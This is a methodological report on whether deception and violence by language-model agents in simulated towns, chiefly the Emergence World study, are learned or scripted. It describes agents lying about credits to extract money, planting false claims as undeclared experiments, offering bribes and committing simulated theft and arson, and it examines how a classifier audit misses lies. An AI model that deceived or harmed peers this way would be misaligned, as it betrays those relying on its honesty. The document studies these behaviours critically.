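# How to tell whether deception and violence in multi-agent simulations are learned or scripted

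## What these simulations are and which explanations compete

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model of a population whose members, called agents, are programs that observe a simulated world and choose actions in it. What happens to the population results from those choices. Social scientists have long used such models to study segregation, markets and epidemics. In the past few years, researchers have also used large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, as the agents. In some of these simulations, agents have lied, stolen, burned buildings and voted to delete members of their own population.

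It is hard to tell from a log why a simulated agent deceives or attacks. An agent may attack because attacking benefited it before, because the prompt cast it as a character who attacks, because it was running out of something it needed, or because the designers gave it an attack command and a reason to use it. The logged attack looks the same in every case. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. Different rules can generate the same collective pattern, so the pattern alone cannot identify its cause.

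### Three kinds of agent

The oldest kind of agent follows fixed rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, each household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group, and these local decisions can turn a mixed neighbourhood into a divided one. In Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape, described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), agents compete for resources. The modellers specified when one agent attacks another and what the attacker gains, so the agents could not have learned to fight. But the rules did not specify how fighting would affect the population, and Epstein and Axtell could discover that by running the model. The word "emergent" fits population-level patterns like these, but it causes confusion when writers apply it to an individual agent's act.

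Other agents learn their behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward and a set of possible actions, and a training procedure adjusts the agent, usually a neural network, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Evolutionary methods copy the agents that score well, with small random changes, and discard the rest, so the population improves across generations even if no individual changes during its life. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives two examples of learning by feedback. By playing against itself, the Go program AlphaGo developed strategies that human players had never used, and agents in a simulated physical space learned to use movable objects in ways nobody had specified.

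For trained agents, "learned" strictly means acquired through training. A researcher can test for this by comparing the agent before and after training, then changing the reward and training again. If agents deceive an opponent because deception earns reward, retraining them with a reward that doesn't favor deception should make it fade. Designers still shape the result by choosing the reward and the available actions, but the strategy itself comes from training.

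Language-model agents are harder to classify as learned or scripted. Software sends the model a prompt describing the agent's situation, role and available actions, and the model replies in text. The software then turns the reply into a movement, a message or a call to a tool (a function that changes the simulated world). According to *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent in Generative Agents, an influential early system, stored its experiences as sentences, retrieved the relevant ones, condensed them into broader reflections and used both to plan.

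This gives the agents a flexibility that fixed rules lack. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) contrasts older simulated pedestrians, which minimised a fixed quantity such as distance, with language-model pedestrians that may cut through a park because the weather is nice. But a rule in a prompt no longer has one definite effect, because the model interprets it. When Liu and colleagues phrased a rule about disliking inequality in several ways meant to be equivalent, some wordings raised the collective outcome and others lowered it.

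A language-model agent can have learned something before the simulation or during it. Beforehand, the vendor trained the model on a large body of human text and then adjusted its conduct, which made some behaviours familiar and others unlikely. During the run the model normally stays fixed, and only the text in its prompt changes as memories, diary entries and notes about other agents accumulate. If an agent steals more often after a profitable theft, it may have learned from the record of that theft in its prompt. If it already steals on the first morning, it did not learn to do so from the simulation, though it may have from its earlier training. In this report, "learned strategy" means a behaviour that an agent acquired or strengthened because it brought a reward, and that changes when the reward changes.

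### Emergence World in outline

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually well-documented case. The researchers, who work at the American company Emergence AI, released their prompts and logs. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. A "world" is one complete run of one population. In four of the worlds, all ten agents used the same model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

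Every town had more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools. Each agent had a role, such as risk researcher, conflict mediator or resource strategist, and kept a record of events, a diary and a file on its relationships. Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents could also draft laws, create new agents or remove existing ones, if 70% voted in favour. The prompts included rules against theft, violence and arson, but also described the tools for committing them.

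The headline crime totals in Emergence AI's web account, *Emergence World*, include successful punches, thefts and arsons, but not lying. Other tallies in the same release differ from these totals.

| World | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683, still rising | 10 of 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10; all dead in about four days |
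| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10; all dead within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Each row comes from one representative run. Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration several times and report that each world followed the same general course across runs, though the numbers varied.

In these results, higher violence did not consistently go with lower survival. The most violent world kept its whole population, while a world with almost no crime died out because its agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Any explanation that attributes collapse directly to violence has to account for both worlds.

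Angelo (2026) wrote in Fortune that a Grok society "went extinct within 4 days" (*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). Desmarais reported for Euronews that agents "descended into violence, death and theft when left to their own devices" (*AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*). Shaastra, a university magazine, described agents "given free will" that formed governments and committed crimes.

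Phrases like these already assume what caused the behavior. Agents given a profession, a list of needs and a catalogue of tools are not left to their own devices in the ordinary sense. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes simulations that assign agents roles from open-ended ones, where researchers assign none and watch what develops. Emergence World falls between the two because it had no overall task but gave every agent a role and a goal.

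### Five explanations

Many explanations can fit the same events. For example, a Gemini agent named Flora twice burned the home of Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed world, and twice burned the library. On day 10, after these fires, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues found no other violations in Kade's 4,122 actions. In the all-Claude world, the agent with the same name and role committed none in 1,826 actions.

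**Learned strategy.** According to Emergence AI, such cases suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers in order to compete or survive. The company calls this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct changes with the conduct of the population around it. Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that when agents deceive one another in games such as Werewolf, their behaviour is "not pre-programmed" but arises through interaction and evolves with feedback. Kade's long quiet spell before the thefts is consistent with gradual learning. But drift, as the company defines it, means only that the agent's conduct changed along with its neighbours' conduct. The agent may have copied them, discovered that theft was advantageous, or simply responded to a provocation, which requires no learning.

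**Role-play from training text.** In this explanation, the model continues a character or story that its prompt suggests and its training text made familiar. *The Energy Society* starts from the premise that language models can simulate a wide range of human behaviour because they encode it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, saw some of them kill others for energy, and attributed this to human writing "permeated with survival-oriented reasoning patterns". They call this instinct where others would call it role-play, but both accounts start from the same text. Role-play explains Kade easily enough, since the victim who finally hits back is a stock figure and Kade's message to Flora ("You burned 27 buildings. And I'm still here") could come from a film.

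**Emotion or moral learning** would mean that something like anger, attachment or remorse changes what an agent does, and the change may last. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models had time to evolve distinct personality traits, and it describes Mira, Flora's partner in arson, as having "regretted their actions". Some research supports the idea that emotional states can affect a model's choices. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which emotions shifted models' decisions in games much as they shift people's, but elsewhere they cite the same experiments as showing emotional tendencies unlike those of humans. Anger would explain Kade's thefts, but so far the only evidence of anger is the thefts and the message that came with them.

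**Resource pressure** is the degree to which agents must compete for something they need to survive or score. Masumori and Ikegami found attack rates above 80% in one model when two agents stood side by side with little energy and no source of more. Live Science explains theft in Emergence World similarly, saying some agents discovered that stealing credits could be a better way to acquire resources. Credits buy energy, so Kade's thefts were useful. Resource pressure explains Flora's fires less well, because burning a building yields no credits.

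**The designers' script** is everything the designers wrote that bears on behaviour: rules, rewards, available actions, prompts, roles and the format of memory. A behaviour is a scripted artefact if it appears because the script supplies, names or rewards it, and disappears when that part of the script changes. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) traces this problem to older agent-based modelling, where results depend on the modeller's assumptions and on how the model represents things. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the company Pathway AI, similarly told Live Science that agents in many supposedly open-ended environments are in fact following specific guidance. Kade's script, for example, included a theft command in its list of tools and a role that called for risks other agents avoid.

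*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) takes the opposing view that the collective behaviour of language-model populations is genuinely emergent. In its simulation, ten agents interact over 16 turns while a facilitator's script increases the social pressure. The paper argues that whether the agents comply or resist is determined by how they process that pressure, "not by experimenter instruction". It fairly distinguishes the pressure from the agents' response, but also concedes that the designers wrote the pressure. Only a run without that pressure would show whether the response depends on it.

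Each explanation becomes testable once it forbids something. In their pure forms they commit their holders to the following.

| Explanation | An observation it predicts | An observation it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | The act becomes more frequent after it has paid off and fades when the payoff goes | The act occurs at its full rate from the first opportunity, before any payoff |
| Role-play | A new story with new names changes the rate, though actions and payoffs stay the same | The rate is the same under every story, including one with no familiar characters |
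| Emotion or moral learning | An agent that expresses remorse later refrains, even in situations unlike the original one | Remorse appears whenever the prompt asks for feelings, and later conduct stays as it was |
| Resource pressure | The rate rises as the needed resource shrinks, with the prompt unchanged | The rate is the same in plenty and in want |
| Designers' script | The act disappears with the tool, sentence or reward that invites it | Agents improvise the act by other means after the script stops naming, supplying or rewarding it |

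Timing alone can help show whether agents learned a behavior during a simulation. In the Grok world, fighting broke out within hours of the start, so the agents had little time to learn violence from the simulation before the first punches. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' simulation of how cooperation spreads between agents, some effects appeared in the first period, before any agent had observed its partners, so contagion could not have produced them.

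### How the explanations combine

More than one of the five explanations can apply to the same act. Masumori and Ikegami in effect combine two, arguing that survival habits come from training text and appear under environmental pressure. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, an agent's traits, the constraints of its environment and the feedback it receives jointly shape what it does.

The Emergence World results raise two separate questions: why the worlds differed, and why any crimes occurred at all. All five worlds began with the same script and resources, so neither can explain by itself why Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and Claude agents none. The models differed, and Akkil and colleagues say that a high count under identical rules points to the model "rather than to environmental conditions", although they disclaim causal conclusions about the models later in the paper. But conditions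 shared by all five worlds may still have been necessary for the crimes. Without the punching tool, for example, no agent could punch anyone, so the models would not differ in their number of punches. Gemini agents may commit many crimes only under this script and at this level of scarcity, and comparing the five worlds cannot show whether they would do so under other conditions.

### The order of work

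The tests build on one another. The investigator first defines the act, because a count of lies or attacks means little without a clear rule for what counts. The next step is to read the script, since any invitation to violence has to be found before it can be removed. The investigator then varies the parts of the script, and after that varies scarcity while keeping the wording fixed, so that the effects of hunger can be separated from those of the story. Looking for learning makes sense once it is known what the agent gained from the act and when. Claims about inner states come late because they rely on what agents write about themselves, which is the evidence a prompt can most easily produce. Every comparison then needs repeating in new simulated worlds, because ten agents that talk to, rob and vote on one another for 15 days amount to a single observation of a population.

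## Deciding what counts as a lie or an attack

A simulation's log records tool calls and messages. It doesn't label lies, and it labels attacks only if the designers built tools for attacking. The count of offences therefore depends heavily on the definition an investigator chooses. For the mixed world of Emergence World, published totals range from 237 to 600.

### Two definitions of deception

Signalling theory, the study of how animals influence one another through signals, defines deception by its effects. A sender deceives a receiver when the signal's usual meaning is false, the receiver responds as though it were true, and the sender benefits from the response. For example, females of some firefly species imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that approach. The definition doesn't depend on what the sender believes, so a researcher can apply it by checking a log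 for what a message claimed, what was true at the time and who gained. But it also covers mistakes that happen to benefit the sender, such as when an agent misreports its balance because of a software fault and receives a gift as a result.

The intentional definition is stricter. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) states it for causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect in which players with goals choose the values of some variables. A sender deceives a target about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the target to believe it, the claim is false, and the sender does not believe it. The paper defines "believe" and "intentionally" through behaviour rather than mental states. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. An agent intends an effect if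 it chose its action to bring about that effect, so that some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

To apply this definition, an investigator needs to know how the sender acts when it knows the truth, and whether it would still send the message if doing so could not change anyone's mind. An investigator can seldom learn either from the log of a single run. The definition also requires the deception to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive.

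Akkil and colleagues use a working definition of deception that covers deliberate falsehood, fabricated evidence and manipulation through false pretences. The word "deliberate" makes intent part of the definition, but their method of checking mostly establishes only that a statement was false.

### An agent claims to have no credits

In the most common confirmed lie in Emergence World, an agent tells one peer after another that it has no credits, will shut down and needs one credit. The credit ledger, which is the simulation's record of every transfer, theft and reward, shows that the agent does have credits.

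The ledger shows whether the claim was false, but under the functional definition the investigator also has to find out whether any peer paid. The audit's verdict does not depend on payment. Peers could partly check the plea, because each agent's prompt listed the other residents with a credit bracket, a rough indication of how much each one held. If the brackets separated an agent with no credits from one with 15, a peer had reason to ignore the plea. If every peer ignored it, the sender gained nothing, and the functional definition would not count the plea as deception.

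Under the intentional definition, whether a message is a lie depends on what the sender believed. The software rebuilt each agent's prompt at the start of every turn and included the agent's current balance, so a false plea normally contradicted a number in the sender's own prompt. But if credits arrived after the software had built the prompt, the agent would report an old balance in good faith.

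Akkil and colleagues address this exception in an example from the Grok world. An agent named Mira had about 15 credits when it broadcast that its energy was at 0%, that it was dying and that it needed one credit. It repeated the claim for long enough to rule out a stale prompt. But Mira never spent any of its credits on recharging, which makes the case harder to interpret. If its energy really was near zero, it acted as an agent without credits would, so by the test of Ward and colleagues it may have believed its own claim and been confused rather than lying. If it had plenty of energy, it had no need to recharge and both parts of the plea were false, which looks much more like fraud. Mira's energy level at the time would distinguish these explanations, but the summary of the case does not include it.

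Other statements that the audit counts as confirmed falsehoods could also be honest mistakes. In the mixed world, Genome told a peer that it had sent one credit, two seconds after the transfer failed for lack of funds. Genome may have lied or overlooked the error message. Another agent claimed that a proposal had passed, 37 hours after the town rejected it. That agent had voted on the proposal but may not have known the result.

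The weakest case is a mention of a resident called Lux v1.07, which Akkil and colleagues count as a fabrication because no such agent ever existed. But they also report that the Town Hall recorded that a proposal to create Lux had been implemented. An agent that trusted this record had good reason to believe Lux existed.

Players of poker or the party game Werewolf accept beforehand that others will try to mislead them. A successful bluff in these games still meets both definitions of deception, but it breaks no norm and is weak evidence about how the player would behave outside the game. An investigator should therefore record whether a statement was a lie and, separately, whether the rules permitted it.

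It is unclear whether Emergence World prohibited deception. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but later say that soft violations, their category for deception and similar conduct, break no explicit rule. In the prompt they reproduce, violence is criminal and theft is illegal. The five articles of the town's original constitution do not mention lying.

The question matters most for a group of messages in the Claude world, where agents planned to publish claims they knew to be false to measure how the town would react. In one message Anvil, the capability architect, told Spark, the innovation leader, to post a false claim on a blog or the public billboard. Akkil and colleagues classify 11 such flags as declared experiments and leave open whether they are violations. As far as the published description shows, the other residents had not agreed to a game of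 bluffing. These are the audit's clearest cases of intent, since the agents wrote that the claim was false and that they wanted to see whether others would accept it.

### The audit of suspected lies

Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds for candidates. The model processed the actions in batches of 50 and flagged any that involved violence, theft, arson, deception or resource hoarding. The researchers used only the deception flags for soft violations. They then compared each of the 81 flags with the credit ledger, the records of votes and proposals, and the action log.

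| World | Flags for deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | Not deception | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the Claude world, only 21 of 52 flags (40%) were correct. The classifier flagged some true accusations as fabrications, including a complaint in the Gemini world that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, which the ledger and the action log both confirmed. Residents of a town with more crime have more true accusations to make, so this error makes violent towns look more dishonest than they are. The classifier also mistook offers to buy votes for lies, which explains all four of its flags against Claude agents in the mixed world.

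Seventeen flags could not be checked, including one on an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. Akkil and colleagues call such claims unverifiable because they leave no record, but they also state that no tool can alter the ledger, so the boast was false. It is unclear whether the agent believed it. Agents in the Gemini world kept up elaborate shared stories with no basis in the recorded state of the town, so an agent there could have sincerely believed a false claim.

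The Claude world, with no recorded crimes, had the most confirmed deception. When Angelo's headline called Claude "the safest", that was true of punches, thefts and fires, but it does not extend to honesty. The lead over the other worlds is less secure than the table suggests, though:

- The 29 Claude flags came from only about six episodes, because one plea sent to five peers produces five flags.
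- Nearly all the confirmed Claude lies were about credits, which are the easiest claims to check. If the nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were all lies, that world would have 21 to the Claude world's 18.
- The Claude world ran for the full 15 days, and the Grok agents were all dead in about four. Per day, that is 1.2 confirmed lies in the Claude world and about one in the Grok world.

What remains is that a population can have a spotless record on violence and theft and still deceive its members about money.

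The audit began with flagged actions, so it could not find lies that the classifier had missed. The classifier received at most 300 characters of each action's details and nothing from outside its batch, which makes omissions and misleading half-truths hard to detect. When a batch failed, the software recorded all 50 actions as innocent. This happened to four batches in the Claude world, four in the Grok world and one in the Gemini world. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have judged Gemini 3 Flash, a related model, too leniently, a bias that Akkil and colleagues acknowledge but did not measure. They confirmed that the classifier had flagged every call to the punching, stealing and burning tools, but those acts are easier to detect than lies because the tool names identify them. The breakdown by model assigns ten of the mixed world's confirmed lies to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, although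 the total is 12.

Akkil and colleagues also looked for bribery and vote-buying, and the totals depend on whether one counts offers or completed deals. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers to pay someone to harm or pressure a third party. Across all five worlds, the researchers counted two completed vote purchases and no completed bribes. Neither purchase strictly meets their own rule, which requires a transfer of credits together with the promised vote. In the Grok case, two agents exchanged votes without transferring any credits. In the mixed-world case, the recipient returned the money and publicly rejected the deal.

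The bribery rule has a different flaw, which is that it counts a bribe only if the paid agent carries out the harm. Nobody in the Claude world punched, stole or burned anything, so the rule could not detect bribes there even if agents offered them.

### Violence in a world without a tool for killing

Violence can also be defined by either effects or intentions. The first definition counts any act that damages another agent or deprives it of something it needs, while the second counts acts that an agent chose in order to do harm, including those that failed. Akkil and colleagues instead calculate their crime totals by counting successful calls to the punching, stealing and burning tools.

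Two people who apply this rule to the same log should get the same number. However, the rule defines crimes by the names of the tools used, so it counts a punch with no lasting effect but not persuading the town to vote a rival out of existence. It also leaves out failed attempts. That is sensible for measuring harm but not for measuring an agent's readiness to attack, since a thief whose target has just walked out of range was as willing to steal as one who succeeded.

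Threats are another borderline case. Agents had a tool for intimidating one another, but the paper's definition of the crime measure excludes it. On the front page of the project's code repository, however, Akkil and colleagues say the same measure covers crime rate, arson, theft and intimidation.

None of the tools killed agents directly, since agents died only when their energy ran out or the town voted to remove them. The paper lists the effect of a punch only as "Damages target", so it is unclear whether the target loses energy. If it does, enough punches could kill it. Comparing victims' energy immediately before and after a punch would show whether punches reduce it.

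It is clearer how theft and arson can lead to a death. A thief takes all the victim's credits, up to ten, and the victim needs credits to recharge. Agents can recharge only at home, and a fire closes a building for four hours. Each time Flora burned Kade's home, Kade could not recharge until it reopened, which could kill an agent already low on energy.

"Killed" can mean that other agents voted to remove the victim, or that the victim ran out of energy because an attacker took away its credits or access. To establish the second, the investigator has to show that the victim could have recharged before the attack, that the attack prevented it, and that the victim had no other way to get energy in time. An agent that died with unspent credits and an open home was not killed in this sense.

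The survival figures count only the agents alive at the end, so they don't show how the others died. The Grok world had ten deaths and 183 crimes, but those totals would be the same whether its agents killed one another or died because they stopped recharging.

Removal by vote can be hard to classify. In their web account, Akkil and colleagues report that an agent named Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. They describe this as voluntary participation in its own termination, but the vote also needed the support of others. A written definition has to specify whether such a death is a killing, a suicide or neither.

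### Why the crime totals disagree

The published crime totals for the mixed world differ by a factor of more than two.

| Total | Where it appears | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 352 | The company's web account | No counting rule given there; the paper defines the measure as successful punches, thefts and arsons |
| 237 | The paper's table of offences by agent | According to its caption, uses of the punching, stealing and burning tools |
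| 600 | The classifier's unchecked output | Every flagged action, including lies, failed attempts and mentions of earlier offences |

The figure of 600 is inflated because the classifier can count two offences when an agent steals and then notes the theft in its memory. Akkil and colleagues publish this output for completeness and do not use it as a measure of crime. The classifier also overcounts in the other worlds, with 1,018 flags for 683 crimes in the Gemini world, 414 for 183 in the Grok world, and 23 for 2 in the GPT-5-mini world.

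The method of counting also changes when crime appears to level off. In the web account, crime in the mixed world climbs steeply until 8 April and then flattens. In the classifier's output, the total rises from 410 on 8 April to 563 on 11 April and flattens only after that. A reader who relied on the web account would therefore look for whatever calmed the town on 8 April, when by the classifier's count crime was still rising.

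The gap between 352 and 237 has no such explanation. It could come from treating failed attempts, intimidation or dates differently, or from a mistake. The gap affects one of the study's more striking results, that two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences, or 91%. If the total is 352, their share falls to 61%, and the table does not assign the additional 115 offences to any agent.

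Two entries in the table conflict with the paper's text. The first is Flora's number of arsons, which is 28 in the table and 56 in the text. Because one figure is double the other, the log may have recorded each fire twice, or one figure may include failed attempts, but neither explanation is confirmed. Other details in the text give some support to the larger number. Kade accused Flora on day 10 of burning 27 buildings, and Flora set 12 fires on day 12. If both figures are right, Flora set at least 39 fires, more than the table's 28. However, Kade's accusation is an agent's claim and also needs checking. Accepting 56 would raise the table's total to 265, still 87 short of the total in the web account.

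The second conflict concerns Kade, for which the table lists two thefts and one further violation. According to the text, that violation was a call to the intimidation tool, which the caption does not include. At least one of the 158 offences in the table's general column was therefore a threat, and the table does not show how many of the others were. Under the paper's definition of the crime measure, Kade committed two crimes, not three. This correction is substantial because Kade's whole record is three acts and the researchers use the case to illustrate normative drift.

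A complete log would quickly resolve all these questions. Akkil and colleagues describe the logs as released, but on 13 June 2026 their repository's front page still listed the full tool-call data as "coming soon".

### A procedure for counting

These problems suggest the following procedure for measuring deception or violence in a simulated population.

1. **Write the definition first.** Before opening the log, decide whether threats, failed attempts, declared experiments and permitted bluffs count. For deception, state whether the definition requires a gain for the sender, a false belief in the receiver, or knowledge on the sender's part that the claim was false.

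2. **Keep a log of the true state of the world.** For every statement, store the speaker's balance, energy and location, the relevant votes, and the exact prompt the speaker had received. The state of the world shows whether the statement was false, and the prompt shows whether the speaker had the correct information. Diaries may also help to establish intent, but they need separate testing.

3. **Have people check a sample, including actions the classifier passed.** Checking only the flags reveals false alarms but not missed lies. Suppose that readers examine 3,000 unflagged actions chosen at random and find no lies. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Across some 70,000 actions, that would allow about 70 missed lies, nearly as many as the 81 flags in the whole Emergence World audit.

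4. **Count attempts and completions separately.** Attempts are better evidence of what an agent was willing to do, and completions are better evidence of the harm it did. The Grok world's bribes show how far apart the two can be.

5. **Group actions into episodes.** Fix a rule in advance, for example that the same false claim by the same agent within one day is one episode. Report both numbers, since five copies of a plea reach more victims than one but reflect a single decision to lie.

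6. **Report rates as well as totals.** By their totals, the Gemini agents look almost four times as criminal as the Grok agents, but the Grok world was also far shorter-lived, and both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day. Rates per action are useful too, and comparisons between models and roles depend on them, but they favour busy agents, because every harmless action lowers the rate. Dividing by the number of days each agent was alive avoids this, and an investigator can report both.

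## Reading what the designers wrote

After defining an act, an investigator needs to find everything in the script that bears on it. In a simulation with language-model agents, the script includes the prompt, the tool descriptions, any documents that agents can look up, and the software that controls what agents can do and remember. A single phrase in any of these can make a harmful act more likely. Designers do not always describe their script accurately.

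### Seven questions about each act

The audit takes one kind of act at a time, such as punching or lying about money, and asks the following.

1. Does the script make the act possible? If no tool can start a fire, agents can talk about arson but cannot commit it. The investigator should check the code as well as the prompt, because the software may block a command that the prompt offers.
2. Does the script name the act? An agent that reads the word "steal" every turn does not have to think of stealing for itself.
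3. Does the script reward the act? The reward that the prompt promises and the reward that the software pays can differ, so both need checking.
4. Does any role call for the act?
5. Does the script forbid it? The exact words matter, and so does the place where agents come across them. An agent may never open a rulebook in the town hall.
6. Does the software punish it? A warning with no penalty behind it belongs under the previous question.
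7. Does memory keep the act in view? A record of past attacks that returns in every prompt can sustain a feud that the agent would otherwise drop.

The answers show whether an agent could commit the act and whether something in the script suggested, rewarded or assigned it, but not whether the script caused it. A model may ignore a sentence that looks inflammatory to a human reader and react strongly to one that looks harmless. The investigator can use the audit to choose which parts of the script to change in later runs, and only those runs can show whether the parts affected the agents' behavior.

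### What the Emergence World script contains

Akkil and colleagues published the prompt template, the ten role texts, the original constitution and the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and arson. The completed template describes the other residents, the agent's role, relationships and memories, and its levels of four needs: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Rules about money, general guidelines and civic duties follow. Under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", the agent reads that empty talk and passive observation make energy and influence fall faster. It also reads, in capital letters, that it will die at zero energy, so inactivity looks dangerous.

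The published configuration gave every agent in every world access to the full set of tools. This contradicts Live Science's report that programmers taught some of the models violence and theft, while other models picked them up from their surroundings. The table applies the first six questions to four acts. It omits memory, which works in much the same way for all four.

| Question | Punching | Stealing credits | Burning a building | Lying about one's credits |
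|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible? | Yes, at close range | Yes, at close range | Yes, at or near the building | Yes, through any speaking tool |
| Named in the prompt? | Yes | Yes, with the command | No, only in the tool's description | No |
| Rewarded? | The prompt promises influence | Up to ten credits | No stated reward | Only if a peer pays |
| Part of a role? | "physical confrontations" (conflict mediator) | "Take what you can" (intelligence specialist) | No | "spread strategic information" (behaviour analyst) |
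| Forbidden? | Called criminal | Called illegal | Called an extreme criminal act | No rule in the published texts |
| Punished by the software? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, but witnesses learn who did it | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

According to the prompt, agents can raise their influence by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, posting on the public billboard, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The designers list punching, intimidation, kissing, flirting and hugging as examples, then add that physical violence is criminal.

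Some of the peaceful routes take far more work than a punch, which needs only one command and a victim within reach. A proposal needs the support of 70% of the town, and a background program rejects blog posts that are too short, lack a picture or show little effort. But a hug is as easy as a punch and comes under the same promise, so the need for influence gives agents a reason to do something physical but no reason to prefer violence.

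The tool catalogue lists only damage to the target, so it is also unclear whether a punch raises influence. If the software never gave the promised reward, the promise could still have prompted the first punches, but agents could not have learned to punch by being rewarded for it. An investigator with the full log could check both points by comparing agents' influence just before and after each punch.

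Readers of the paper can easily miss this invitation. When Akkil and colleagues set out the rules on violence, they quote the sentence about social dominance without the list that names punching, though they describe the quotation as verbatim. The list appears only in the full template, several pages earlier.

The prompt's explanation of money names stealing alongside earning, spending and transferring credits. It gives the command for stealing and adds that stealing is "not recommended, is illegal, risky" and may damage relationships if the thief gets caught. This mixes advice with law and presents theft as one of the ways to obtain credits.

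Theft also brings in credits quickly. Agents start with three credits, so robbing a neighbour on the first day can double a thief's balance, and a later theft can bring in ten. Legal earnings have to wait for the next grant round, and peers may refuse a request for credits. After a theft, the software sends the thief home, where it can recharge at once, which makes theft especially convenient for an agent close to death.

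The designers' descriptions of theft in the prompt and in the tool differ in ways that could affect behaviour. The prompt shows a command with a space for the amount, so an agent might intend to take one credit, but according to the tool's description, the command takes everything the victim has, up to the limit. The prompt also suggests that a thief might escape notice, but the tool's description includes the warning that "the victim and nearby characters will know it was you". An investigator who treats the size of a theft as a sign of greed, or an open theft as a sign of boldness, may be attributing to the agent something the software determined.

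The prompt does not mention arson. Agents read about it in the tool's description, which tells them to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording restricts arson, but it also supplies three motives and addresses the agent as someone playing a character, so the agent could read it as a cue to act on them. Since fires earn no credits and the script states no other reward for them, this is the clearest invitation to arson in the published texts.

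If the wording of that invitation encouraged arson in the mixed world, it did not do so for every agent with a grievance. Flora burned Kade's home twice, and Kade had the tool to retaliate but never set a fire.

### Crimes without penalties

The published texts describe punching, theft and arson as crimes, but none contains a direct instruction not to commit them. Human criminal codes also often define an offence without commanding anyone to avoid it, but they set a penalty. In Emergence World, the description of punching mentions only that assault "may result in consequences".

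Whether an offender was punished depended on the other residents. A victim could file a complaint at the police station, but the only listed effect is that a complaint then exists. The four background programs that Akkil and colleagues describe administer the town hall, write a newspaper, review blog posts and check code, and none of them handles complaints. To punish an offender, residents had to propose a sanction and get it past the 70% threshold, which is hard when several voters may be offenders themselves.

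The software could have prevented attacks. Some collaborative tools work only after the other agent has consented, and voting works only in the town hall, but punching requires only a nearby target. Akkil and colleagues call an instruction in a prompt a soft constraint, which a model can fail to follow, and contrast it with a software check that blocks an action even if the model attempts it. They used only a soft constraint against violence so that they could observe it.

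The constitution adds little, since none of its original five articles mentions violence, theft or arson. It condemns inactivity instead. Failing to participate violates civic duty, and "stagnation is a breach of the Social Contract". One article counts only changes to the state of the world as action. Read literally, that excludes giving a speech but includes setting a fire, though the designers presumably had code and buildings in mind.

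Agents also changed these rules by passing laws. Within a day, agents in the Claude world had adopted about a dozen measures, including a tax on inactivity and a standard for public claims, and by the end they had added 32 articles to their constitution. From the second day, the towns therefore had different laws. An audit of a long run needs a dated copy of the rules, marking which ones the designers wrote and which the agents added.

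### Whether the rules forbade lying

Akkil and colleagues contradict themselves on whether lying was prohibited. They say the prohibitions on lying and resource hoarding reached agents through the constitution, remarks in the prompt, and tool descriptions. Readers can check each of these in the paper's appendix.

The constitution comes closest to a rule on honesty where it requires evidence for claims of discovery or progress. It also disqualifies grant pitches that do not link to verifiable work. These provisions make one kind of lie unprofitable without forbidding it, and they do not cover an agent that begs for credits it does not need. The authors identify two prohibitions in the prompt, one about violence and one about theft. The three tool descriptions they reproduce concern punching, stealing and arson. None of this material contains a rule against lying or hoarding.

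This result covers only the texts printed in the paper. The descriptions of the speaking tools, or a fuller prompt in the project's repository, could contain a ban on lying, so an investigator should check them before concluding that it was allowed.

The classifier that searched the logs for lies did receive such a rule. Its instructions listed deception and hoarding among the breaches of "the world's explicit rules" that it had to find. It may therefore have judged agents by a rule that nobody had given them.

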